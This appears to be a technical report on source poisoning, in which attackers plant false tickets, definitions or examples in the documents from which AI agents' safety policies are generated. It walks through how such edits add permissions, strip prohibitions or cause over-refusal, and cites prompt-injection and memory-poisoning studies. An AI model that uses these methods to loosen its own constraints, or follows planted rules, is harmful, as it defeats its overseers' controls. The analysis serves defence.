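# Poisoned source documents: attacks on AI agent policies that are generated from specifications, tickets and design documents

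## What is an agent's safety policy, and what does it mean to poison its source?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as sending mail, reading files or running commands. Organisations limit their agents with a policy, a set of rules that allows some actions and blocks others. People used to write these rules by hand, but some organisations now use a policy generator, a program that turns existing specifications, tickets, design documents and similar material into rules. The generator is usually built on a language model. In source poisoning, an attacker changes one of the source documents so that the policy generated from it serves the attacker.

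### Agents, tool calls and policies

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that takes self-directed actions toward a goal set from outside. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the loop it runs in. An ordinary control program gives the model the user's request and the record of everything done so far. The model replies with a tool call or ends the task. A tool call is a request to run one named function with particular values, for example "send mail" with a recipient, a subject and a text. The control program runs the function, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Because the model only produces requests, a natural place for a check is just before the control program runs the function.

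The running example is an invented human-resources assistant that answers employees' questions, reads closed cases in the company's case portal and sends mail. A policy generator writes the assistant's policy from the product specification, the development team's tickets and the descriptions of the assistant's tools.

A sensible policy for this assistant would let it read closed cases, keep it out of salary records and restrict its mail to addresses inside the company. Such rules follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of Android, which keeps each app out of other apps' files. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, calls strict adherence to the principle critical and warns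 that organisations often ignore it. One of its examples is a calendar bot that can access everybody's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

### Two ways to enforce a policy

Enforcement means checking each agent action against the policy, which fixed code can do. In the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud company, the sentence "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars" corresponds to a coded condition that compares the amount in the tool call with 1000. The check runs at a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to the AWS security blog, the gateway blocks everything that no rule allows. Text in an attacker's email cannot change how the code compares the two numbers. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) likewise write in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that an attacker cannot "convince" such a security layer to ignore its rules.

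The alternative is a second language model that reads the rules and judges the agent's inputs and outputs. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, built one for a real human-resources application. A model can apply rules that are awkward to put in code, such as a ban on help articles from which a reader could identify an employee, but it also makes mistakes. In their tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, classified 68 to 73 percent of inputs and outputs correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends combining hard limits in code with a second agent that checks new tasks against the policy.

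### Why organisations generate policies

Fixed rules suit a program with one purpose, but a general-purpose agent's purpose changes with each user request. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a payment tool. The agent needs the tool when a user asks it to refund last week's payer, but not when a user asks for a summary of the inbox, and a payment made during the summary is theft. A fixed rule must either allow the tool for both tasks or forbid it for both.

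Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, measured this dilemma on a small scale. They gave an agent 20 office tasks involving files and email, and planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws.

- Under a strict fixed policy, which blocked every change to files or mail, the agent finished none of the tasks.
- Under a loose fixed policy, which blocked only deletion, it finished 12.2 on average, but the policy did not stop the forwarding.
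- Under a policy generated for each task, it finished 12.0, and the policy blocked the forwarding except where the user had asked the agent to carry out whatever urgent emails requested.

The researchers tested only a few tasks and wrote them themselves, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is hard to dispute. An expert could presumably do better by writing a policy for every situation, but as Tsai and Bagdasarian admit, that would take more experts than anyone can supply.

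Volume is another reason to generate policies automatically. Mondl and colleagues worked with an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. An earlier team had hand-coded only 23 of those rules. Few businesses have just one agent, either. The software vendor Jitterbit surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers for *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* and found that businesses using agents have 28 on average. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, in which 94 percent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent had done the work to ensure this. A security vendor commissioned that survey, and vendors profit from alarming numbers, but probably few companies write 28 careful policies by hand and keep them current.

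AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced a commercial service that converts rules in everyday language into code and checks every request against them.

### The chain from document to decision

Every arrangement of this kind has four steps:

1. Source documents: any text from which the policy comes. Besides specifications, tickets and design documents, this includes tool descriptions and instruction files, which are files in a code repository (AGENTS.md, for instance) that tell coding agents how to work there.
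2. The policy generator, which reads the documents and writes rules.
3. The policy, which is the resulting set of rules.
4. Enforcement, by fixed code or by a model.

A generator *G* turns documents *D* into a policy *P* = *G*(*D*), and enforcement lets an action through only if *P* allows it. An attacker who poisons the source replaces *D* with *D′*. The generator, still working normally, then produces *P′* = *G*(*D′*), and enforcement correctly applies *P′* to every later action.

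Suppose someone files a ticket for the human-resources assistant, claiming that an outside payroll contractor needs case summaries by mail. The contractor does not exist, but the generator treats the ticket as one more requirement and writes a rule that allows mail to the contractor's address. The rule is well-formed and is part of the official policy. When the assistant later tries to mail a case summary to that address, the enforcement code correctly applies the rule and allows the mail. The log records an allowed action. An engineer who inspects the generator, the policy file and the enforcement code will find no faults.

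Security researchers know this weakness in general terms. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based check on agents' tools, acknowledges that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a wrong rule reliably produces a wrong decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the policy among the parts that must be correct for any security to hold, and treats whether a policy captures its owners' intent as an open research problem. Tiffany and colleagues write that "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all." That is true when an attacker controls the whole policy. An attacker who controls one ticket among hundreds may get only one bad rule into the policy, which is less damaging but harder to notice.

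Mathematical proof alone does not protect a policy from a poisoned source. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses a safety request and a description of the agent to generate both a policy and a set of constraints that the policy must provably satisfy. A false statement in the request can end up in both the policy and the constraints, in which case the proof still succeeds.

Least privilege has the same problem. In Kholkar and Ahuja's system, the agent may do only what its design documents explicitly permit, which is a good rule as long as the documents are accurate. Once they include the false ticket, sending mail to the contractor counts as necessary for the task.

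### Hidden commands, false requirements and their relatives

A poisoned document may contain a hidden command, which is text that tells the model what to do. This is usually called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text induces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Hidden commands work because, as NIST explains, language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can treat data as instructions.

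A false requirement is a believable statement about what the system should do that is untrue or harmful, like the ticket about the payroll contractor. It contains no instructions to a model, so a filter that searches for them will find nothing. The statement need not look suspicious either. In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which an outsider files an ordinary-looking feature request and the coding model that implements it drops a security precaution. To recognise the payroll ticket as false, a reader has to know something about the company's contractors.

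Data poisoning is a different attack, despite the similar name. It means planting false or malicious examples in the data a model trains on or retrieves from, though NIST reserves the term for training data. For instance, an attacker might add insecure code to a training set so that the model later recommends insecure code. Source poisoning doesn't change the model, so the same generator will produce much the same policy as before if it is given the original document. The two attacks overlap when a generator retrieves its source documents from a searchable store and the attacker plants a document there.

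In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target by tampering with something the target depends on and trusts. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then approves payments through it. Source poisoning is a supply-chain attack in which the attacker tampers with documents instead of software components.

### The attacker

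Throughout this report, the attacker can edit or add source documents but cannot change the generator, the enforcement code or the model. NIST calls the ability to alter material a model will read "resource control". This attacker is weak by the standards of computer security, more like someone with an account on the ticket tracker than an intruder on the server.

Research on agent policies often assumes that an attacker cannot tamper with the policy or the material it is generated from. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the attacker controls the request to the agent but cannot modify the policy. Tiffany and colleagues allow their attacker up to complete control of the agent's model, but assume that the policy generator's inputs contain nothing malicious and that tools behave as documented. Tsai and Bagdasarian have the developer mark out a trusted context, the information that the developer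 has decided an attacker cannot alter, and let the generator see only that. They acknowledge that more trusted context makes the policy more accurate but also gives an attacker more to work with.

These assumptions are reasonable for a personal assistant whose policy comes from its owner's own request. They are much harder to defend when the policy comes from a specification that several teams edit, or from a tracker where customers can open tickets.

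### One task or a standing rule

In an ordinary prompt injection, the agent reads hostile text in a web page or email that it opens during a task. The text changes what the agent tries to do next but not its policy, which may still block the attempt. When the task ends, the text usually leaves the model's context and stops affecting the agent.

A poisoned source document takes effect earlier, on the rule itself. Tiffany and colleagues explain that enforcement can safely consult hostile data, for example by comparing a payment with a transaction record, because the data cannot alter the criteria of the check. Poison in the generator's input does alter the criteria, and the resulting bad rule covers every task and user within its scope. Deleting the false document does not remove the rule; someone has to generate the policy again. Systems that generate a fresh policy for each task do not keep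 the bad rule after the document is deleted, but they repeat the error for as long as it stays among their inputs.

Source poisoning is the weaker attack in one respect, because a rule that allows too much does no harm until an agent attempts a bad action. The agent might do so through its own error, at a dishonest user's request, or because of a prompt injection. This is only mildly reassuring, since policies exist to stop such attempts. A rule that blocks too much, however, causes over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate actions, as soon as it is in force.

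Experiments on agents with persistent memory, which keep notes from one session to the next, show that an agent can keep following a rule after the text it came from is gone. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) distinguishes attacks that force a bad response at once from attacks that corrupt stored memory and take effect in a later session. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the delayed kind, using an attacker with no direct access to the agent's memory, code or system instructions. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient of expense reimbursements. When the user later asks for a routine expense summary in a new session, the note is gone, but the summary still names the attacker's company. Among agents that had stored a rule planted in outside content, 59 to 76 percent of later decisions followed it, depending on the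 agent and model. In 56 percent of cases, on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no irregularity in how it worked.

Those rates exclude every case in which the agent never stored the rule, and the first task in each test explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, so they overstate how often such an attack would succeed without that request. They are better evidence that a stored rule persists than that it is easy to plant. Memory also differs from policy, because a remembered rule influences what the agent tries to do, while a policy determines what it is allowed to do. But Wang and colleagues' principle that permission to supply information is not permission to set rules applies equally to policies. A policy generator that reads tickets can easily let someone who is only permitted to supply information set rules.

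Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found a similar effect in an actual security policy. A single successful prompt injection led a defence that learns its own rules to adopt one so broad that the defence refused legitimate requests while still blocking the original attack.

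## How do current systems turn documents into policies?

The damage a false ticket can do depends on which documents a policy generator reads and whether anyone checks the rules before they take effect. Researchers have described three generators in enough detail to trace how a sentence in a document becomes a rule, and AWS sells two more. All five produce rules that stay in force across tasks. Tsai and Bagdasarian's Conseca and the later system Progent instead write a new policy for each user request.

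### Design documents become instructions for a judging model

Kholkar and Ahuja's Policy-as-Prompt uses documents that a software team already produces. It reads product requirements, usually written by product managers; technical designs, written by engineers; and the prompts in the application's source code. Most of these writers are probably not thinking about access rules. Before extraction starts, GPT-4o replaces every image in the documents with a text description, so a diagram can also influence the policy.

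The system then builds the policy in four steps:

1. A model finds the sentences that state a security rule or a limit on data. It sorts them into four categories: inputs the agent should accept, inputs it should refuse, outputs it may produce and outputs it must not produce.
2. A second model checks that each rule is accurate and in the right category.
3. The system attaches examples from the same documents and records which passage each rule came from.
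4. It compiles the rules and examples into two prompts for a judging model, one for checking what users send to the agent and one for checking what the agent produces.

In the human-resources application, a sentence limiting the assistant to resolved cases in the case portal became a rule about acceptable inputs, so the judging model should refuse a request for sales records. While the agent runs, the judging model returns a verdict with a short reason, and ordinary software allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert.

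A security engineer has to review the two prompts before anyone deploys them. The engineer can approve them, edit them directly, or reject them, in which case someone has to correct the earlier material and generate the policy again. In the trial, the engineers asked for small changes to both policies and then deployed them.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested the system on two internal projects, the human-resources assistant and an assistant for a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's networks for attacks. Security engineers wrote reference policies by hand, and the researchers counted how many of the engineers' rules each model found in the documents. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3 percent of the rules for human resources but only 19.4 percent for the security centre. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found less than 5 percent for either. The judging step worked better, with about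 70 percent accuracy using GPT-4o, but Gemma 1B, a very small model, was right only 32 to 42 percent of the time when choosing between two options, which is worse than random guessing.

GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and a current model would very likely find many more of the rules. The tests were also small, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well such a system would work today, though the design is still a good example of the type.

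Kholkar and Ahuja also plan to automatically rerun the whole process whenever requirements, designs, code or data formats change significantly. They would keep old versions and run tests to catch unwanted changes. Rerunning the process would keep the policy up to date, but it would also carry a false edit into a new draft policy that nobody had requested. Another plan is to search the logs of the agent's conversations and tool calls for candidate rules. Those logs would then be source documents, written in part by everyone who talks to the agent.

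### Policy text becomes Cedar rules

Mondl and colleagues' pipeline, published in June 2026, produces code instead of prompts. It writes rules in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for access control. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. For example, it might forbid any change to a medical record until the user confirms it.

The pipeline reads the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions its developers write for it), the definitions of its tools, and any policy documents the organisation has. Compliance or security staff usually write the policy documents. The tool definitions come from whoever built the tools, often an outside company.

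Ordinary code first converts the tool definitions into a schema, which lists the tools and values that rules may mention. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules, and two critics check the draft. One is fixed code that looks for syntax and logic errors and can send the draft back up to three times. The other is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compares the rules with the original text.

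That comparison guards against mistranslation, as the second model in Policy-as-Prompt does, but it also helps preserve a false requirement in the source text. A draft that omits the requirement matches the text less closely, so the critic should send it back.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-records tasks. It had no safety policy, so they took their 88 rules from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 had written 50 of those rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. The other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis that generated 5,138 candidate requirements. Hong and colleagues reduced these by random sampling and by having a model merge similar ones. They automated the work to keep their own bias out of it, which is reasonable in an experiment. But it means models wrote both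 the source document and the rules made from it, and nobody tested the pipeline on a policy that a hospital uses.

The borrowed policy had faults even without an attacker. Hong and colleagues reviewed its 88 rules by hand and set aside 31. Some of these gave information instead of stating a requirement, some concerned the wider computer system rather than the agent, and some were rules the model had invented that the available tools could not support.

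Mondl and colleagues' comparison with the 23 hand-coded rules may overstate how well their pipeline did, because in a later version of their paper, Hong and colleagues count 34 rules that code can enforce, with a working check for each. The Cedar approach produced no rules for four of the policy's eight sections, which cover matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself, because assessing these requires judging language.

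To measure enforcement, the researchers replayed recorded runs of the agent and noted whether the Cedar rules would have blocked anything. The rules blocked 30.3 to 57.7 percent of runs on ordinary tasks, depending on how the agent's tools were set up. When the prompts were designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy, they blocked 72.0 to 85.7 percent. This looks like a policy that can tell attacks from normal work, until one separates out the runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record:

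| Type of task | Runs with an attempted write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 259 | 253 |
| Manipulative | 99 | 99 |

A single rule that banned all writing would have done slightly better. The two rules that fired most often forbid any write until the user has confirmed it, and hardly any of the recorded runs met that condition. The rules also blocked runs without a write. Mondl and colleagues describe such runs as impossible to block, but their own totals include 94 that were blocked on ordinary tasks in one setup alone.

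A live agent might still be useful under this policy, because when it hits a block it can ask the user to confirm and then try again, which a recording can't do. Mondl and colleagues say they did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, and they warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way. Hong and colleagues did measure this for their own checks. On three benchmarks, agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, perhaps because a blocked agent gets clear feedback and finds a safe alternative. But they chose those checks by hand and verified each one against the benchmark's data, so the result doesn't carry over to rules written by a model.

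The block rates also include the effect of rules that the policy text alone would not have yielded. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy these rules from Hong and colleagues' program code to make the comparison with the earlier work fair.

The resulting policy's base rule allows every action that no other rule forbids, so an attacker gains when a prohibition is left out or given an exception. AWS's product instead denies by default, so a missing permission blocks legitimate work, and an attacker needs to get a permission added.

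### Instruction files become checks on coding agents

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that have an instruction file for coding agents. Agents read these files but often fail to follow them, especially when the existing code does things differently. ContextCov turns the instructions into programs that check what the agent does. For instance, VS Code's instruction file forbids a certain command for compiling the program, and an agent that tries it with ContextCov running gets an error message quoting the rule.

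The project's maintainers normally write the instruction file. ContextCov splits it by its headings, so that an instruction under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend. GPT-5.2 then rewrites each instruction as a rule that makes sense on its own and classifies it by type. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a short program to check each rule about commands, coding style or project structure. Some design principles are too vague to check with a program, so ContextCov gives them to a judging model, which can issue warnings but can't block anything.

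ContextCov confirms that each program runs, then saves it in a file. Developers can read, change or disable the checks in that file before they take effect, but they don't have to. When someone edits one section of the instruction file, ContextCov regenerates only the checks for that section.

Sharma designed ContextCov to interpret ambiguous instructions strictly. If a line tells agents to use the package manager pnpm, ContextCov blocks three rival programs throughout the project, even if the author had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that developers notice excessive blocking and can correct it, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed. That is reasonable for an instruction file written in good faith, but strict interpretation also means that one vague sentence can forbid far more than a reader would expect.

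Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. With ContextCov, 88.3 percent of the agent's finished changes contained no violations. The figure was 67.0 percent when the agent only had the instruction file in its prompt, and 50.3 percent when a second model reviewed its work and gave feedback. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs with ContextCov (57.3 percent) than with the instruction file alone (53.0 percent).

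The compliance comparison is biased toward ContextCov because Sharma scored all three methods with ContextCov's own checks, and only the ContextCov agent had received feedback from those checks while it worked. A separate model that reviewed the finished changes found no problems in 30.1 percent of those made with ContextCov and 29.2 percent of those made without it. The checks also make mistakes, and people who examined a sample of 384 reported violations agreed with about 83 percent of them. The gain in bugs fixed is better evidence that the method helps, since it comes from the benchmark's own tests.

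As in the medical experiment, a model wrote the source documents. The bug-fixing tasks date from before projects commonly wrote instruction files, so Sharma had a model compile the files from each project's contributor guides and settings.

Sharma designed ContextCov to restrain well-meaning agents that make mistakes, and says it isn't meant to stop a malicious actor. Sharma assumes that authorised maintainers wrote the instructions and that nothing in the repository is hostile, and advises organisations to guard instruction files as strictly as the files that control their automated builds. That advice seems right, since both kinds of file determine what software will do without further human involvement.

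Sharma suggests that an agent that hits a badly scoped rule could propose a correction to the instruction file, which is in tension with the advice above. If maintainers got used to accepting such proposals, the agent would be helping to write the rules that bind it, and anyone who could mislead the agent could influence its policy.

### Commercial generators

AWS's AgentCore Policy is the commercial product closest to these research systems. Its original generator takes a short description of the rules a customer wants, limited to 2,000 characters according to AWS's command reference page, *start-policy-generation*. The service uses this description and information about the agent's tools to draft rules in Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it also checks the drafts against the tool schema and warns about rules that look too loose or too strict. AWS expects security,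 compliance and operations teams to write the rules. Because the description is so short, its author can easily compare it with the result.

A newer version reads whole policy documents. It produces rules in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. As InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains, Dogwood rules can take account of what the agent has already done. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a bank whose compliance team already keeps a rulebook for its human staff. The generator works through such a document as follows:

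1. It splits the text into single rules, since one sentence often contains several.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express. These include vague duties, such as acting in the customer's best interest, and rules that depend on public holidays.
3. It translates the remaining rules, using the names in the tool schema.
4. Fixed code checks each translation and returns any errors to the model, which tries again a limited number of times.

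One of the bank's rules requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. The generated version forbids such a refund unless the session record includes an approval for the same charge from the last 30 minutes.

Even a rulebook that no one has tampered with leaves some details for the generator to fill in. Another of the bank's rules caps the total "transferred" in 12 hours at $50,000 but doesn't specify whether failed attempts count. The generated policy counts them. AWS considers this the safer reading, but advises customers to state such details explicitly.

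The system turns sentences that grant the agent an ability into permissions and sentences that limit the agent into prohibitions. Where the two conflict, the prohibition takes precedence. If the human-resources assistant ran on this system, the false ticket about the payroll contractor would produce a permission to mail the contractor. That permission would have no effect if another rule prohibited mail to outside addresses. Authors can therefore protect the most important limits by stating them as prohibitions.

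AWS leaves the final check to people. The service shows each rule next to the sentence it came from, but AWS says its automatic checks can't confirm that a rule expresses what the author meant, so the document's owner has to judge that. For the original generator, AWS says customers should review and test the drafts before using them in production. The service deletes unused drafts after seven days, so putting a draft into force takes a separate step, which a script could presumably take as easily as a person. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode for testing, which records what a policy would decide without applying the decision.

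AWS's other generator, Automated Reasoning checks, examines what a chatbot tells people instead of what an agent does. A company might use it to check that a human-resources chatbot answers questions about parental leave correctly. According to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, the customer uploads a PDF or pastes in text of up to 50,000 characters, and the service turns it into logical if-then rules. Customers can add instructions about which parts of the document to use. They can also merge later documents into an existing policy, so one policy may have many authors.

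For documents in ordinary prose, AWS suggests having a language model rewrite the text as numbered rules before uploading it, and comparing the result with the original. The Dogwood guide recommends removing background and commentary. This advice helps make the translation accurate, but reviewers often need the background to recognise a strange rule. They can more easily question a requirement to send case summaries to a contractor when the document also includes who asked for it and why.

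The service also produces a fidelity report, which links each rule to the statements behind it and scores how accurately the policy represents the document. AWS recommends showing this report to the experts who wrote the document, since they can check it without reading formal logic. The report is useful for finding mistranslations, but not for finding false statements in the document itself.

Some products skip policy generation and have a model read the rules as people wrote them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions, guided by plain-language entries in a settings file. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that most individual and team plans use this mode by default, so this kind of enforcement is already common. Because the model reads the rules directly, changing the text changes the policy.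 Anthropic warns that an exception added by a single developer can override one of the organisation's ordinary blocking rules. An organisation that wants a firm limit has to put it in a separate setting, which takes effect before the classifier sees the action.

### Who writes the inputs, and who approves the result

Only Policy-as-Prompt requires a person's approval. The table below compares the five generators. Their developers don't always say who writes the inputs, so the column for this is based partly on how companies usually divide the work.

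| System | Inputs | Usual authors | Form of policy | Enforcement | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kholkar and Ahuja's Policy-as-Prompt | Product requirements, technical designs, prompts from source code | Product managers, engineers | Rules and examples in a prompt | Judging model | Yes, a security engineer |
| Mondl and colleagues' pipeline | System prompt, tool definitions, policy documents | Agent developers, tool makers, compliance staff | Cedar rules | Fixed code | No, but engineers can read the rules |
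| Sharma's ContextCov | Instruction files | Project maintainers | Small programs, plus guidelines for design principles | Fixed code, plus a judging model that only warns | No, review is optional |
| AWS's AgentCore Policy | Short descriptions or whole policy documents, tool schema | Security, compliance and operations teams, tool makers | Cedar or Dogwood rules | Fixed code at a gateway, which can also call content classifiers | AWS advises review, and drafts need a separate step to take effect |
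| AWS's Automated Reasoning checks | Uploaded documents, optional instructions | Human-resources, legal and other specialists | Logical rules | Logical check of a chatbot's answers | AWS advises review |

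## What can a false document do to the policy made from it?

A false document can damage a policy in five ways:

- It adds a permission.
- It removes a prohibition.
- It redefines a term, so that an existing rule covers more.
- It supplies a labelled example that teaches a judging model the wrong boundary.
- It makes a rule so strict that the rule blocks legitimate work.

### Comparing policies as sets of actions

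*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) writes *A*(*P*) for the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. Let *P* be the policy that a generator makes from honest documents and *P′* the policy it makes from poisoned ones. Assume for now that the generator makes no mistakes, so *P* is what the organisation intended. Any tool call in *A*(*P′*) but not in *A*(*P*) is an opening for the attacker. Any tool call in *A*(*P*) but not in *A*(*P′*) is legitimate work that the agent can no longer do, which is over-refusal. A change is an expansion if it creates at least one opening, and a narrowing otherwise.

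A simplified version of the human-resources assistant can send four types of record (resolved cases, open cases, salaries and IT logs) to three kinds of recipient (the employee who owns the case, the HR team and an outside address). That makes 12 possible actions. The intended policy allows two of them: sending resolved cases to the case owner and sending resolved cases to the HR team.

| | Case owner | HR team | Outside address |
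|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved cases | Allowed | Allowed | Opened by a false exception |
| Open cases | Opened by a false definition | Opened by a false definition | Opened by the two together |
| Salaries | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| IT logs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Suppose a false document contains an exception that lets an outside auditor receive resolved cases. The policy then allows 3 actions instead of 2. If the document instead defines "resolved" to include open cases, the policy allows 4, because the old rule now covers two types of record. A document with both falsehoods raises the number to 6 (two types of record times three recipients). Together the falsehoods add four actions, one more than the sum of their separate effects. A blanket ban on sending records lowers the number to 0, which gives the attacker no openings but stops the assistant from doing its job.

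The number of allowed actions can be misleading. A policy that allowed only mailing resolved cases to an outside address would allow fewer actions than intended, but it would still be an expansion. A message to the HR team and a leak to a stranger also count equally. Looking at which actions changed is better, and software can do this automatically, though it can't determine which changes the organisation wanted.

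Some systems, such as the agent control program described in *Agentao* (2026), let a policy allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. A false document could move an action from "ask" to "allow", which removes the user's chance to refuse. It therefore makes sense to leave actions that need confirmation out of *A*(*P*), so that this change counts as an expansion.

### How the damage happens

Adding a permission is the simplest case, since the generator only has to translate a false sentence accurately. How much the permission helps the attacker depends on what the rest of the policy already allows. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns written policies into coded checks on tool calls. In its banking tests, the rules allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. Across 288 attack runs, the checks blocked every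 payment to the attacker's account. In 8 runs, the agent diverted a payment to someone already in the history, which the policy permitted but which is of little use to an attacker who doesn't control that person's account. A false document that listed the attacker as an approved payee would make the policy allow payments to the attacker's own account.

Policy generators sometimes lose prohibitions and conditions without any attacker. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked Claude to translate access rules from English into code with a single prompt. Only 3 of 8 prohibitions became active bans. Claude also dropped the ownership condition from 3 of 5 rules that limited people to their own records, and the status condition from 4 of 9 rules about things like pending orders. They also describe a related error in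 which a rule about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule about all nurses. All the programs compiled, so a syntax check would not have caught these faults.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's multi-step pipeline did much better, with 7 of 8 bans correct and no missing ownership or status conditions, though these are tiny samples. To catch missing conditions, it searches the original text for phrases such as "their own records" and checks that the code has a matching condition. If an attacker has already deleted the phrase from the document, the pipeline has nothing to match and will accept the broader rule as correct.

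A false document can change what a rule allows by redefining a term, even if the sentence that states the rule stays the same. For example, "The assistant may send resolved cases to the HR team" still looks harmless after the document redefines "resolved". If the policy is code, the generator has to turn "resolved" into a condition, perhaps a list of case statuses, and the false definition adds a status to that list. If a model judges actions against the policy instead, it receives the definition as text and may not follow it.

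*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching each category's definition to the wrong category name and having models sort political texts into the categories. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions for only 3 to 13 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept to the original meanings for 21 to 56 percent. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions for at most a quarter of texts. This was a harsher test than stretching "resolved" to cover open cases, because every name contradicted its definition, and newer models may well follow definitions more closely.

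Some developers are trying to make models follow policy changes more reliably. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a model that judges content against changeable rules, acknowledges that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee a new judgment. Its training data therefore include the same content under different rules, some with a wider scope or an added exemption. An organisation that changes its rules needs a model like this, but the training also makes the model more likely to follow a false definition.

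A false document can also influence a judging model through labelled examples. Kholkar and Ahuja's generator marks each example it copies from the design documents as following or breaking a rule. For the human-resources application, an anonymous support ticket is an example of acceptable input, and a ticket with an employee's name and number is an example of unacceptable input. If a false document presented a ticket with personal details as acceptable, the prompt would contain a correct rule and an example that contradicts it.

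Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that a model could follow a false example over a correct definition. In another test, the researchers left the correct definitions in the prompt but swapped the labels of two categories in the examples, such as assassination and terrorism in reports of political violence. On those reports, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.43. The effect varied a lot, and on sentences from party platforms the score fell only from 0.57 to 0.54. When the researchers also swapped the definitions to match the examples, the model scored 0.79 on the violence reports, measured against the swapped definitions. A model may therefore follow a consistently false document almost as well as an accurate one.

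They relabelled all the examples in the two categories, so the experiment doesn't establish what a single false example would do. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested an even more lopsided case, in which all eight examples in the prompt had the same label. Six small models then got at most 12 percent right on items that belonged under the other label. These were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and which a company is unlikely to use as a judge. The effect was much smaller in one instruction-trained model that Liu prompted in the usual chat format.

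Ordinary sentences can produce over-strict rules. Yu and colleagues' generator turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the authentication tools, so no conversation could have got past that point. The generator also turned an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time such a request makes sense. The researchers replayed this second rule over recordings of an agent's successful work and found that it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

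Both instructions were written in good faith, and Yu and colleagues caught both faults before using the rules. Still, an attacker can evidently stop an agent from working without putting anything as conspicuous as a blanket ban in the document.

### Why the default matters

A policy also needs a default for actions that no rule mentions. AgentCore blocks them, so an empty policy denies everything, according to Cedar's documentation.

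Under this default, the human-resources policy needs only two permissions, one to send resolved cases to the owner and one to send them to the team. If the policy also bans outside addresses and a false document removes that ban, the policy still allows only those two actions, because nothing permits mail to outside addresses.

The opposite default allows everything that no rule bans. To allow only the same 2 actions, the policy needs four bans, covering open cases, salaries, IT logs and outside addresses. Losing the ban on outside addresses raises the number of allowed actions from 2 to 3, because resolved cases can then leave the company. Losing all four bans raises it to 12, whereas losing every rule under the blocking default lowers it to 0. People also notice wrongful refusals sooner, because employees complain when the assistant refuses to send them their own case, but hardly anyone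 reports that it would send too much.

The ban on outside addresses is still worth having in AgentCore, where bans override permissions. A false permission for the auditor then leaves the number at 2. The number rises to 3 only if the generator writes the permission and also exempts the auditor from the ban, because an exemption does not by itself permit anything, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Requiring both changes makes the attack harder, but perhaps not by much, since a single sentence about the auditor could lead the generator to make both.

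Giving bans priority protects against false permissions, but it also makes the policy more vulnerable to over-refusal, because one false ban cancels every legitimate permission it covers.

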